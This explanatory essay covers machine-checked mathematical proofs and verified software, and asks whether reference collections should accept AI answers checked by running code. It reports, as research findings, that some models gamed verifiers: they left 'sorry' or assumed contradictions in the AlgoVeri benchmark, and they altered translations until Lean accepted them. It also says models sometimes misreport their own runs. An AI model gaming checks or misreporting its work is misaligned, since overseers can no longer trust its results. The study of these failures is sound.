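Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Claude wrote the 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. Nobody has to read the whole proof to know that the theorem holds, because Lean checks it. The final statement is short and uses only addition, powers and whole numbers, so there is little room for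 error in translating it into Lean.

Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991 to describe how waves focus. Roughly, a wave can become extremely concentrated, but only briefly, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and completed a Lean version the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI published both the ordinary proof and the Lean version.

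The same announcement included a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. The announcement also included a physics result that had not been checked in Lean, which experts, including a Nobel laureate, were reviewing. Fortnow's list covers an earlier OpenAI release. In its notes on that release, OpenAI warns that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

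Formal proofs also expose mistakes that human reviewers missed. The startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The theorem's proof fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers during the work.

A Lean proof can cover less than the papers published with it. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers by one of its models that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean theorem establishes that the conjecture is false, which requires only one exotic sphere. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many,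 but the Lean theorem doesn't include that claim. The Lean proof also takes a different route from the lead paper, so it settles the conjecture without checking that paper's argument.

### Programs proved correct for every input

The same methods can prove that a program meets its specification on every input. In the coin program with its loops in the right order, the key is a statement that stays true throughout the run, called a *loop invariant*:

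After the program has processed some of the coin values, `ways[t]` is the number of collections worth *t* that use only those values.

Before the program processes any coin values, the only possible collection is the empty one, which is worth 0, so `ways[0]` is 1 and the rest are 0. Suppose the invariant holds and the program adds the 5-cent coin. Every collection worth *t* either has no 5-cent coin, in which case the old count includes it, or has at least one. Removing one 5-cent coin from a collection of the second kind leaves a collection worth *t* − 5, which the program has already counted. The program adds the counts for the two kinds, so the invariant still holds. After the last coin value, `ways[t]` must be the right answer for every *t*. The argument works for any list of positive coin values without repeats, and a formal specification would have to include that condition. If the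 list contained 2 twice, the program would count some collections more than once.

*AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, measures how well models can write both a program and its proof. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, gave each model a description and an expert-written formal specification, and let it revise its work after error messages. They used three verification tools: Lean; Dafny, which does more of the proving automatically; and Verus, which works with programs in the language Rust. A second model then judged whether each verified program was really the algorithm requested. The table gives the number of tasks out of 77:

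| Model and tool | Verified | Verified and judged to be the right algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Dafny | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Verus | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Lean | 18 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Dafny | 43 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Verus | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Lean | 7 | 6 |

These models are no longer the best available, so the success rates are out of date. The gap between the two columns comes partly from programs that cheated, either by telling the tool to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows, or by leaving a `sorry` in the proof. Other programs had valid proofs but used a simpler algorithm than the task called for. For example, one task called for a method of tracking which items belong together that uses a particular shortcut to save time. A program without the shortcut still meets the specification, because it gives the same outputs and the specification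 doesn't mention speed.

Zhao and colleagues also explain why a specification for sorting needs two parts. The output must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input. Without the second part, a program that always returned the list 1, 2, 3 would be provably correct.

The tools deserve different amounts of trust. Dafny relies on a large program called a solver to decide whether each logical condition holds, and researchers have found bugs in such solvers. Lean requires the author to write more of the proof, but the kernel that checks it is much smaller than a solver.

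### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project that applied proofs to software people already use. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size can cause a crash, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

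EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs covering 239 entry points in 123 libraries. An entry point is a place where a fuzz test passes data to a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer built into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover a noticeable fraction of them.

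OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its memory.

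The guarantee is narrow. It covers only programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Most computers and phones use other processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. The model of the computer has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and it leaves out hardware faults and libraries loaded while the program runs. The guarantee also doesn't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call.

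These theorems also prove much less than correctness, since a library that misread every XML file would satisfy them as long as it never crashed. But hardly anyone wants a program to crash, so there is little doubt that this specification matches what users want.

In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. The tests can't rule out every mistake in the description, but they compare it with real Python, which the proof alone does not.

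### When the proved statement is not the question

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina's Lean statement kept both equations but wrongly restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. When the original step had the correct value, 45, Kimina correctly allowed *x* to be any real number.

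Cornish and colleagues call this *silent correction*. They tested for it using 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions and an altered, usually false, version of each. If a prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translation had almost certainly changed the meaning. All four specialised translation models often corrected false steps, and those that translated correct steps best were the most likely to do so. General models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it much less. The method misses translations that change a step's meaning without changing whether it is true, so it gives only a minimum estimate of how often translations change the meaning.

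This weakness matters most when someone uses Lean to check a model's reasoning, because the purpose is to find the wrong steps. *LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar problem in its system for helping students with proofs. Experts who reviewed the system's translations found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't fit. Lean rejected the literal translation, so the system revised it until Lean accepted it, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake.

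Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations of whole theorems are faithful. They used 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation *compiles* if Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, whether or not it means the right thing. Language models then judged the meaning, and a second review, by people or by models, covered every translation that compiled but that the judges rejected:

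| Translator | Compiled | Accepted by the judges | Real errors among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with Lean and search tools | 198 | 131 | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 3 of 29 |

Human reviewers identified the errors in the first row and found that about 4% of the accepted translations they sampled were also wrong. Roughly 30% of GPT-5.2's compiling translations therefore had the wrong meaning. The newer models did far better, and most of the translations the judge rejected from them were in fact faithful. Their error rates remain unknown, because other models reviewed the rejected translations and nobody reviewed the accepted ones. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

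One of GPT-5.2's errors came from a Lean convention. The textbook says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks almost the same, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false. The three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which shows how hard such differences are to notice.

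Another translation error made a condition always true. A theorem about functions requires that every loop in a region map to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The translation required this of only at least one loop, and a loop that stays at one point already qualifies.

Feedback from Lean raised the share of GPT-5.2's translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but the judges rejected the translations behind 22 of those points. As with faulty tests, a model that revises until a check passes may change what it was supposed to preserve.

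Proofs about software have the same problem, and the program may also need translating. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the model printed in the original paper on Etcd's method. The model passed every check of its form but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program by fixed rules where possible, or running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. They work for a company that sells verification, but following this advice doesn't require buying it.

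Several checks can expose a bad statement before anyone relies on its proof. For some of the hardest tasks in AlgoVeri, Zhao and colleagues proved that each part of the specification could be satisfied, and that removing any part would allow unwanted behavior. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove in Lean that differently written translations of the same theorem were equivalent, and succeeded for 113 of 183 pairs. As with programs, though, two translations based on the same misreading will also be equivalent. A reader can also look for an example that meets a theorem's assumptions. Ten 1-cent coins meet the assumptions of the coin theorem. Kimina's theorem assumes a whole number x with 3ˣ = 5, and none exists, so the failed search should prompt the reader to recheck the statement.

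## Whether a reference corpus should accept answers checked this way

The people who maintain a reference corpus have to decide which answers to publish. Someone who wants them to accept answers from a code-running model might argue like this:

1. The model ran its code.
2. The run shows that the answer is right.
3. Right answers belong in the corpus, whoever wrote them.

If all three premises are true, the answer belongs in the corpus. But any of them can fail while the others hold.

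### Did the code run?

Contributors usually submit text, which can include a false claim such as "I ran this and got 10". Models sometimes misreport their own runs, and a person can edit a log before pasting it. Maintainers can run the program themselves instead of relying on the model's report or the pasted log.

Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, works this way. According to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, every change has to pass automated tests before it enters the main version, which must compile without errors and contain no `sorry`. Mathlib's servers compile each proof again, even if the contributor reports that it compiled on their own computer.

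A question-and-answer site could do the same for a short program that needs no outside files. This would be harder for a search that took weeks or a repair to a live server, so the site would have to trust whoever ran the program and kept the log. But rerunning the faulty coin program would confirm only that it prints 128.

### How many wrong answers get through

For most checks, the more defensible premise is that an answer that passes is likely enough to be correct to justify publishing it. Saying that a run shows the answer is right would be too strong.

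Suppose a site receives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Its check accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the site publishes 760 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Of the published answers, 7.3% are wrong.

The site then adds a second check of the same quality. If this check is independent of the first, it accepts 95% of the 760 right answers and 30% of the 60 wrong ones, which leaves 722 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

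But the two checks may share a weakness, such as the same misreading of the question. Suppose the second check repeats the first check's miss on 48 of the 60 wrong answers, or four in five, and independently passes 30% of the other 12. It then passes about 52 wrong answers in all.

| Checks | Right answers published | Wrong answers published | Share of entries that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
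| One | 760 | 60 | 7.3% |
| Two, independent | 722 | 18 | 2.4% |
| Two, the second usually repeating the first's misses | 722 | about 52 | 6.7% |

Both versions of the second check throw away 38 right answers. The independent one removes 42 wrong answers, while the other removes only about 8. If the second check repeated more than about 93% of the first one's misses, the share of wrong entries would be higher than with a single check. A label that reads "passed two checks" would not distinguish between these cases.

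The share of accepted entries that are wrong also depends on how many answers are right to begin with, as it does with repeated attempts at hard problems. If only 400 of the 1,000 answers were right, 32% of the entries that passed the single check would be wrong. A site that uses models only for questions nobody has managed to answer could easily start with so few right answers, because those questions are probably harder than average.

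The 7.3% should be compared with the error rate of entries a collection already accepts, because human contributors make mistakes too. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports a search for counterexamples to claims in papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30.49% had a minor error that was easy to fix. For 137 papers from August and September, the figures were 1.46% and 16.06%.

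Gehrunger also writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain some of the improvement. But the later sample is small, and 1.46% of 137 is only two papers. A long paper also has much more room for mistakes than a short answer, so these percentages can't serve as a standard for a question-and-answer site. They do show that a collection can't justify refusing checked AI answers merely by pointing out that some will be wrong. It would need to know how often its human contributors are wrong, which few collections measure.

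### Right answers that don't belong

Collections also reject correct contributions from people. Mathlib's maintainers can turn down a true theorem because it isn't typically taught or studied in a mathematics department, or because it falls outside their own interests and they would have to maintain it. Wikipedia requires published sources, so a correct number from an editor's own program usually doesn't belong there unless it comes from routine arithmetic.

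A correct answer is therefore not guaranteed acceptance, even when a human contributes it. Collections differ on whether it should also matter who or what wrote the answer. Some exclude answers because of their origin, some hold them back until people have checked them, and some judge each answer by its evidence.

### Excluding answers by their origin

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' main reason, that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". They added that wrong answers often looked good, were very easy to produce, and often came from people who couldn't or wouldn't check them.

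These reasons all concern accuracy, but the rule applied whether or not a particular answer was accurate. The moderators said they would impose sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". That can be sensible when an answer takes seconds to produce but an expert to judge. But it uses an answer's origin as a proxy for its quality, and that proxy becomes less reliable as models improve. ChatGPT couldn't run code when the rule was made.

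The ban was still in force in early 2025, but by then the site gave different reasons for it. According to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*, Stack Overflow's help page called AI content "unsuitable for use on Stack Overflow" because users expect human authors and because AI answers can't reliably cite sources. The site added that anyone who wanted an AI answer could get one elsewhere. Better checking could fix only the complaint about sources.

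Wikipedia's English edition adopted a similar rule on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The guideline prohibits using large language models "to generate or rewrite article content", because the resulting text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". Two exceptions let editors use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if the model adds no content and a person reviews the changes, and to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate rules. A week later, the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) had narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits". Neither exception covers a statement that a model has tested by running code.

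The earlier guideline had banned only new articles written from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the change and most strongly supported it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, was worried about scale, because an agent can edit all day and do far more damage than a person. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others.

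A rule about origin works only if someone can tell where an answer came from. Wikipedia's guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so editors need more evidence than style before they impose sanctions. The same problem led to a strike on Stack Exchange, Stack Overflow's parent network. According to the moderators' account in *Moderator-run AI detection accuracy experiment results*, the company told them in May 2023 to stop acting on most suspected AI posts, saying their judgments were often wrong and were biased against non-native English speakers. The moderators disputed this, stopped work in protest, and won an agreement to test their accuracy.

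The company's test showed the moderators screenshots of posts without the question or any information about the author. They objected that in practice they also looked at the time between question and answer, the author's other posts and the edit history, and they designed their own test that included these. Even their strongest evidence about real cases, a collection of roughly a hundred posts, relied on authors admitting they had used AI after a moderator contacted them.

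Excluding answers by origin also discourages honesty, because an answer will be rejected if its contributor discloses that a model wrote and tested it, but may be accepted if the contributor hides this. Readers then don't learn how the answer was made and checked, which they need to know to judge it.

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, compared Stack Exchange communities that banned AI content with those that didn't, before and after the bans. People asked more questions in the communities with bans, but a smaller share of questions got a satisfactory answer within the expected time. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The bans followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the study can't show what a community would lose today by refusing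 answers that a much better model had tested. That loss would probably be greatest in technical communities, where a model can check more of an answer by running code.

### Holding answers back until people have checked them

Stack Overflow's *Answer Assistant* (2025) describes a compromise that Stack Exchange tried in February 2025. A model answered questions that met the site's criteria, and the software hid these answers from the public. Moderators and users with enough reputation (points earned for useful contributions) could see each answer, with a warning that it might be wrong. If enough of them verified an answer and its score was positive, it became public under the name "Answer Bot".

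DevClass reported that the experiment began on three small sites (Arts and Crafts, Raspberry Pi, and User Experience) and was open to users with at least 50 reputation points. Early reaction from Stack Exchange users was largely negative. The company has since ended the experiment, and a later version of *Answer Assistant* describes it in the past tense.

Human reviewers can be a valuable second check if they interpret the question for themselves, because they may read it differently from the model. A reviewer who reads the question first and works out a small case by hand comes close to the independent check in the table above, but one who starts with the model's fluent explanation may accept its interpretation along with its answer. The experiment's published steps required votes, but they didn't require any voter to rerun the code or write down what they had checked.

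Trombetti (2026) proposes something similar for mathematics: ProofForum, a separate site where mathematicians can examine, discuss, correct and attribute AI results, and eventually validate them. Keeping the site separate prevents readers of the main collection from mistaking an unreviewed result for an accepted one.

Mathlib requires final approval from a human maintainer even after a proof checker has confirmed each proof. Using AI is not in itself grounds for rejection, but contributors who used it must state which tools they used and how, and they must understand and vouch for all the code. Rothgang (2025) suggested such a rule in *policy proposal*, arguing that people and AI systems fail in different ways, so a reviewer who knows the origin of some code will look for different mistakes.

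The contribution page also warns that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell far short of mathlib's standards for generality, style and ease of maintenance. Models have become much better at Lean since then, and the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came six months later. But the warning was about the quality of the code, not false theorems, which the kernel had already ruled out.

According to its *Entry Submission*, the Archive of Formal Proofs, an older collection for the proof checker Isabelle, also has referees review every submission, even though a machine has checked it. It asks authors to cite the books or papers behind their proofs, and requires them to agree to maintain the entry or find someone who will.

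### Judging each answer by its evidence

Some existing or proposed collections would drop human review. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* quotes rules that Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted in late 2025 for a Lean library called merely-true. The library would accept any AI-written mathematics that compiled without errors, `sorry` or added axioms. It would not require the proofs to be short, general or readable.

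Even this proposal accepted contributions only from accounts with an identifiable link to a person, laboratory or company. The rule was meant to address vandalism, not false proofs. Contributors could change or delete each other's work, and the organisers wanted someone to hold responsible. Morrison said in February 2026 that they had never launched the library.

*Lean Pool* (2026) describes an existing library that AI agents maintain and extend. The Lean kernel checks the proofs. Automated style checks and reviews by language models are meant to keep up the quality of the definitions and theorem statements. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, Lean Pool accepts a project only if it builds without warnings and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A model also reviews whether the project is suitable and significant.

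The weakest part of this arrangement is the review of definitions and statements, which the kernel can't evaluate and which similar models may both write and approve. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2026) asked in *sloplib*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, what would go wrong if AI were allowed to extend a copy of mathlib with long, ugly but correct proofs. He agreed that people would need to check the important definitions, but thought this wouldn't take much time. Chris Henson, another participant, expected it to take a lot of work, since he already spends a lot of effort confirming that AI-assisted definitions match the ordinary ones.

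Readers who don't know Lean also need help telling whether a collection of Lean files proves the result claimed for it. *Palomar*, an announcement on the blog What's new, introduces a registry of Lean-verified mathematics meant to make this clearer.

ArXiv applies a weaker rule to papers, most of which have no machine-checked proof. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked output from a language model. Signs of unchecked output include citations to papers that don't exist and leftover notes from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Authors can still use AI. Because arXiv penalizes carelessness that anyone can see, it doesn't have to guess who wrote each sentence, but a paper that passes may still be wrong.

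### What better checking can't settle

Good enough checks would remove some of the reasons for these rules. Stack Overflow's moderators objected in 2022 that too many answers were wrong and that the wrong ones were hard to spot. If a check accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 30%, only 2 of the 762 entries in the worked example would be wrong, and the objection would mostly no longer apply. Wikipedia is also concerned that models change text until its sources no longer support it. Running code is seldom the right way to address this, because someone has to compare the text with the source.

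People often combine different kinds of reasons. In a discussion on a forum for Python programmers, *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, one participant wrote that ChatGPT "has no concept of correctness", and that a ban would make it clear that people answer questions there. Running and testing code partly addresses the complaint about correctness, but not the view that people should be the ones answering.

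*Reviewers' time* depends only partly on accuracy. In the worked example, 820 entries passed one check and 60 of them were wrong, so reviewers have to read about 14 entries for each mistake they find. After two independent checks, they have to read 41. Better checking therefore saves them time only if they stop reading and accept the errors that remain. The saving can also be lost if entries become so easy to produce that reviewers have more of them to read. In September 2025 mathlib had just under 2,000 proposed changes waiting, and its contribution page tells people who don't want to learn Lean that reviewing their AI-written code takes the maintainers more effort than it is worth. Wikipedia's essay on large language models similarly says that edits made with AI shouldn't add to other volunteers' work.

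Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton raise an objection that applies even when the checking is flawless. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They call the release industrial pollution because it uses up limited human attention. They also distinguish posting a result from submitting it to the community that would examine and absorb it.

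A checked proof that nobody understands contributes little to mathematicians' understanding, but it can still be useful. An engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always terminates can rely on the proof without reading it, and once a theorem settles a conjecture, other mathematicians know which statements they can stop trying to prove. The argument about attention is strongest for a collection whose readers or maintainers have to read every entry. It is much weaker for a separate archive that nobody has to read, as long as people can search it and tell its entries apart from reviewed ones.

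Attribution raises different problems. Trombetti asks who contributed what when a person chooses a problem and guides a model through hundreds of prompts, and the model writes the argument. The answer does not affect whether a proof checker accepts the proof. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (2026) studied how Stack Overflow's contributors reacted to the company's AI projects, and found disputes about attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. People who wrote answers for free may resent a company that sells those answers as training data, even if a model trained on them always answers correctly.

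Some readers expect human authors. Barkeep49, a longtime Wikipedia editor, told Adair, "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans". A community can reasonably make that choice. It is a choice about what kind of collection to be, so no measurement of accuracy would show that it is mistaken. But if a community justifies it by saying that AI answers are usually wrong, it will have to defend that claim again with every new model.

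### When the corpus trains the next model

Developers train models on reference corpora, some of which are intended partly for that purpose. DevClass notes that Stack Overflow supplies data for AI assistants, and Morrison and Commelin hoped that merely-true would serve as shared training data. A wrong entry can therefore affect a model's answers to questions that its author never saw.

The harm from wrong entries depends on how the errors are distributed. In the worked example, one check leaves 60 wrong entries among 820. If these errors were unrelated, right entries on similar questions would greatly outnumber them, and a model might learn mostly the right pattern. But the errors that survive a check are the ones it tends to miss, so they are likely to resemble each other. Suppose 40 of the 60 make the same mistake as the coin program, counting sequences when the question asks for collections,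 and only 10 right entries concern questions of that kind. The corpus is still 92.7% right overall, but 80% of its entries on that kind of question contain the mistake.

Running the code doesn't necessarily stop training from passing on a misreading. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju showed this by planting one in an experiment, but their result doesn't establish how often ordinary training passes on such mistakes.

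DevClass also cites a warning from researchers at Rice University that models trained repeatedly on AI output will lose quality or diversity "without enough fresh real data". That work used image generators and didn't filter out false answers, so it applies only loosely to a collection that checks its entries. A good check can keep the entries accurate, but the collection will still lack variety if every accepted program uses the same method.

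A model can't learn a false theorem from machine-checked proofs, at least in the formal sense, but it can learn bad habits from them. In Buzzard's discussion, Shreyas Srinivas said that some large AI formalisations in computer science don't prove quite what their papers claim, because they rely on overly specialised definitions. He argued that if such work came to outnumber mathlib's carefully designed material, models that learned from it might improve less. Matthew Ballard said that long, untidy proofs take up space a model could use for something more relevant. Both are experienced users' opinions, and nobody in the discussion had measured the effect.

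Training can also make the checks less reliable. If the model that writes an answer and the model that checks it both learned from the same corpus, they share its mistakes. Two checks that were once nearly independent could then move from the 2.4% row of the table towards the 6.7% row, even though each looked as accurate as before on other questions. This would be hard to notice if the answers used to measure accuracy also came from that corpus.

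Maintainers can reduce these risks by marking which entries came from a model and how each was checked. Developers can then leave out weakly checked entries or give them less weight. Stack Exchange's "Answer Bot" account would have made its answers easy to separate. Marking also helps after someone finds a mistake, because maintainers can look for other entries that relied on the same program or check. Correcting an entry doesn't correct a model that has already learned from it, so maintainers should date the correction and keep it visible to whoever trains the next model.

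### What an entry should carry

An entry that includes its evidence lets readers judge it for themselves. Here is what a record for the coin question might contain:

| Part of the record | Entry for the answer "10" |
|---|---|
| The question as read | Count collections of 1-, 2- and 5-cent coins worth 10 cents. Order doesn't matter, and a collection may leave out any kind of coin. |
| The code | The full program, with the log that the sandbox returned |
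| The inputs | Coin values 1, 2 and 5, and a total of 10, all written in the program |
| The environment | Python 3.11, with no extra libraries, files, random numbers or internet connection |
| The source of the expected values | For 3 cents, 2 collections, which a person listed by hand from the question. For 10 cents, 10 collections, from the OEIS. |
| What nobody checked | Other totals and other coin values |

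Suppose a model submits 128 with the same kind of record. The record would show that the model read the question as "count the sequences of coins", so a reader could spot the mistake in seconds without understanding the program. It would also give 3 as the expected value for 3 cents, with the model's own list as the source. That source is a reason for caution, because the same model wrote the answer and the test. A record containing only "passed all tests" would show neither the misreading nor the source of the expected value.

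Contributors probably leave out the source of the expected values more often than anything else, but it is the best guide to whether a check was independent. The same number can come from an official table, a measurement, a second person's calculation or the model's own estimate, and these deserve very different amounts of trust. For a formal proof, the equivalent information is who compared the formal statement with the original question and which axioms the proof uses.

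The record of each answer should list what nobody checked, so that people don't turn a narrow result into a broad one when they copy it. For a search for counterexamples, the record should include the largest number reached. For a repair tested with a stand-in for the real application, it should include the fact that nobody tried the real one. It should also include the model's name and the number of attempts the model made.

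Records also go out of date as the software they depend on changes. The Archive of Formal Proofs updates its entries for each new version of Isabelle and keeps the old versions of each entry, including the original submission. The rules for merely-true instead called for deleting every file that no longer compiled under a new version of Lean, and left it to someone's agent to repair and restore it. A question-and-answer site could rerun stored programs once a year and flag any entry whose output had changed.

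Such a record takes effort to write, but a model can fill it all in within seconds, including the parts that someone else should write. Rerunning the program lets the site confirm the code, inputs and environment, but not that the question was read correctly or that the list of unchecked things is complete. For those, the site needs someone who reads the question before seeing the answer and is willing to sign the result.
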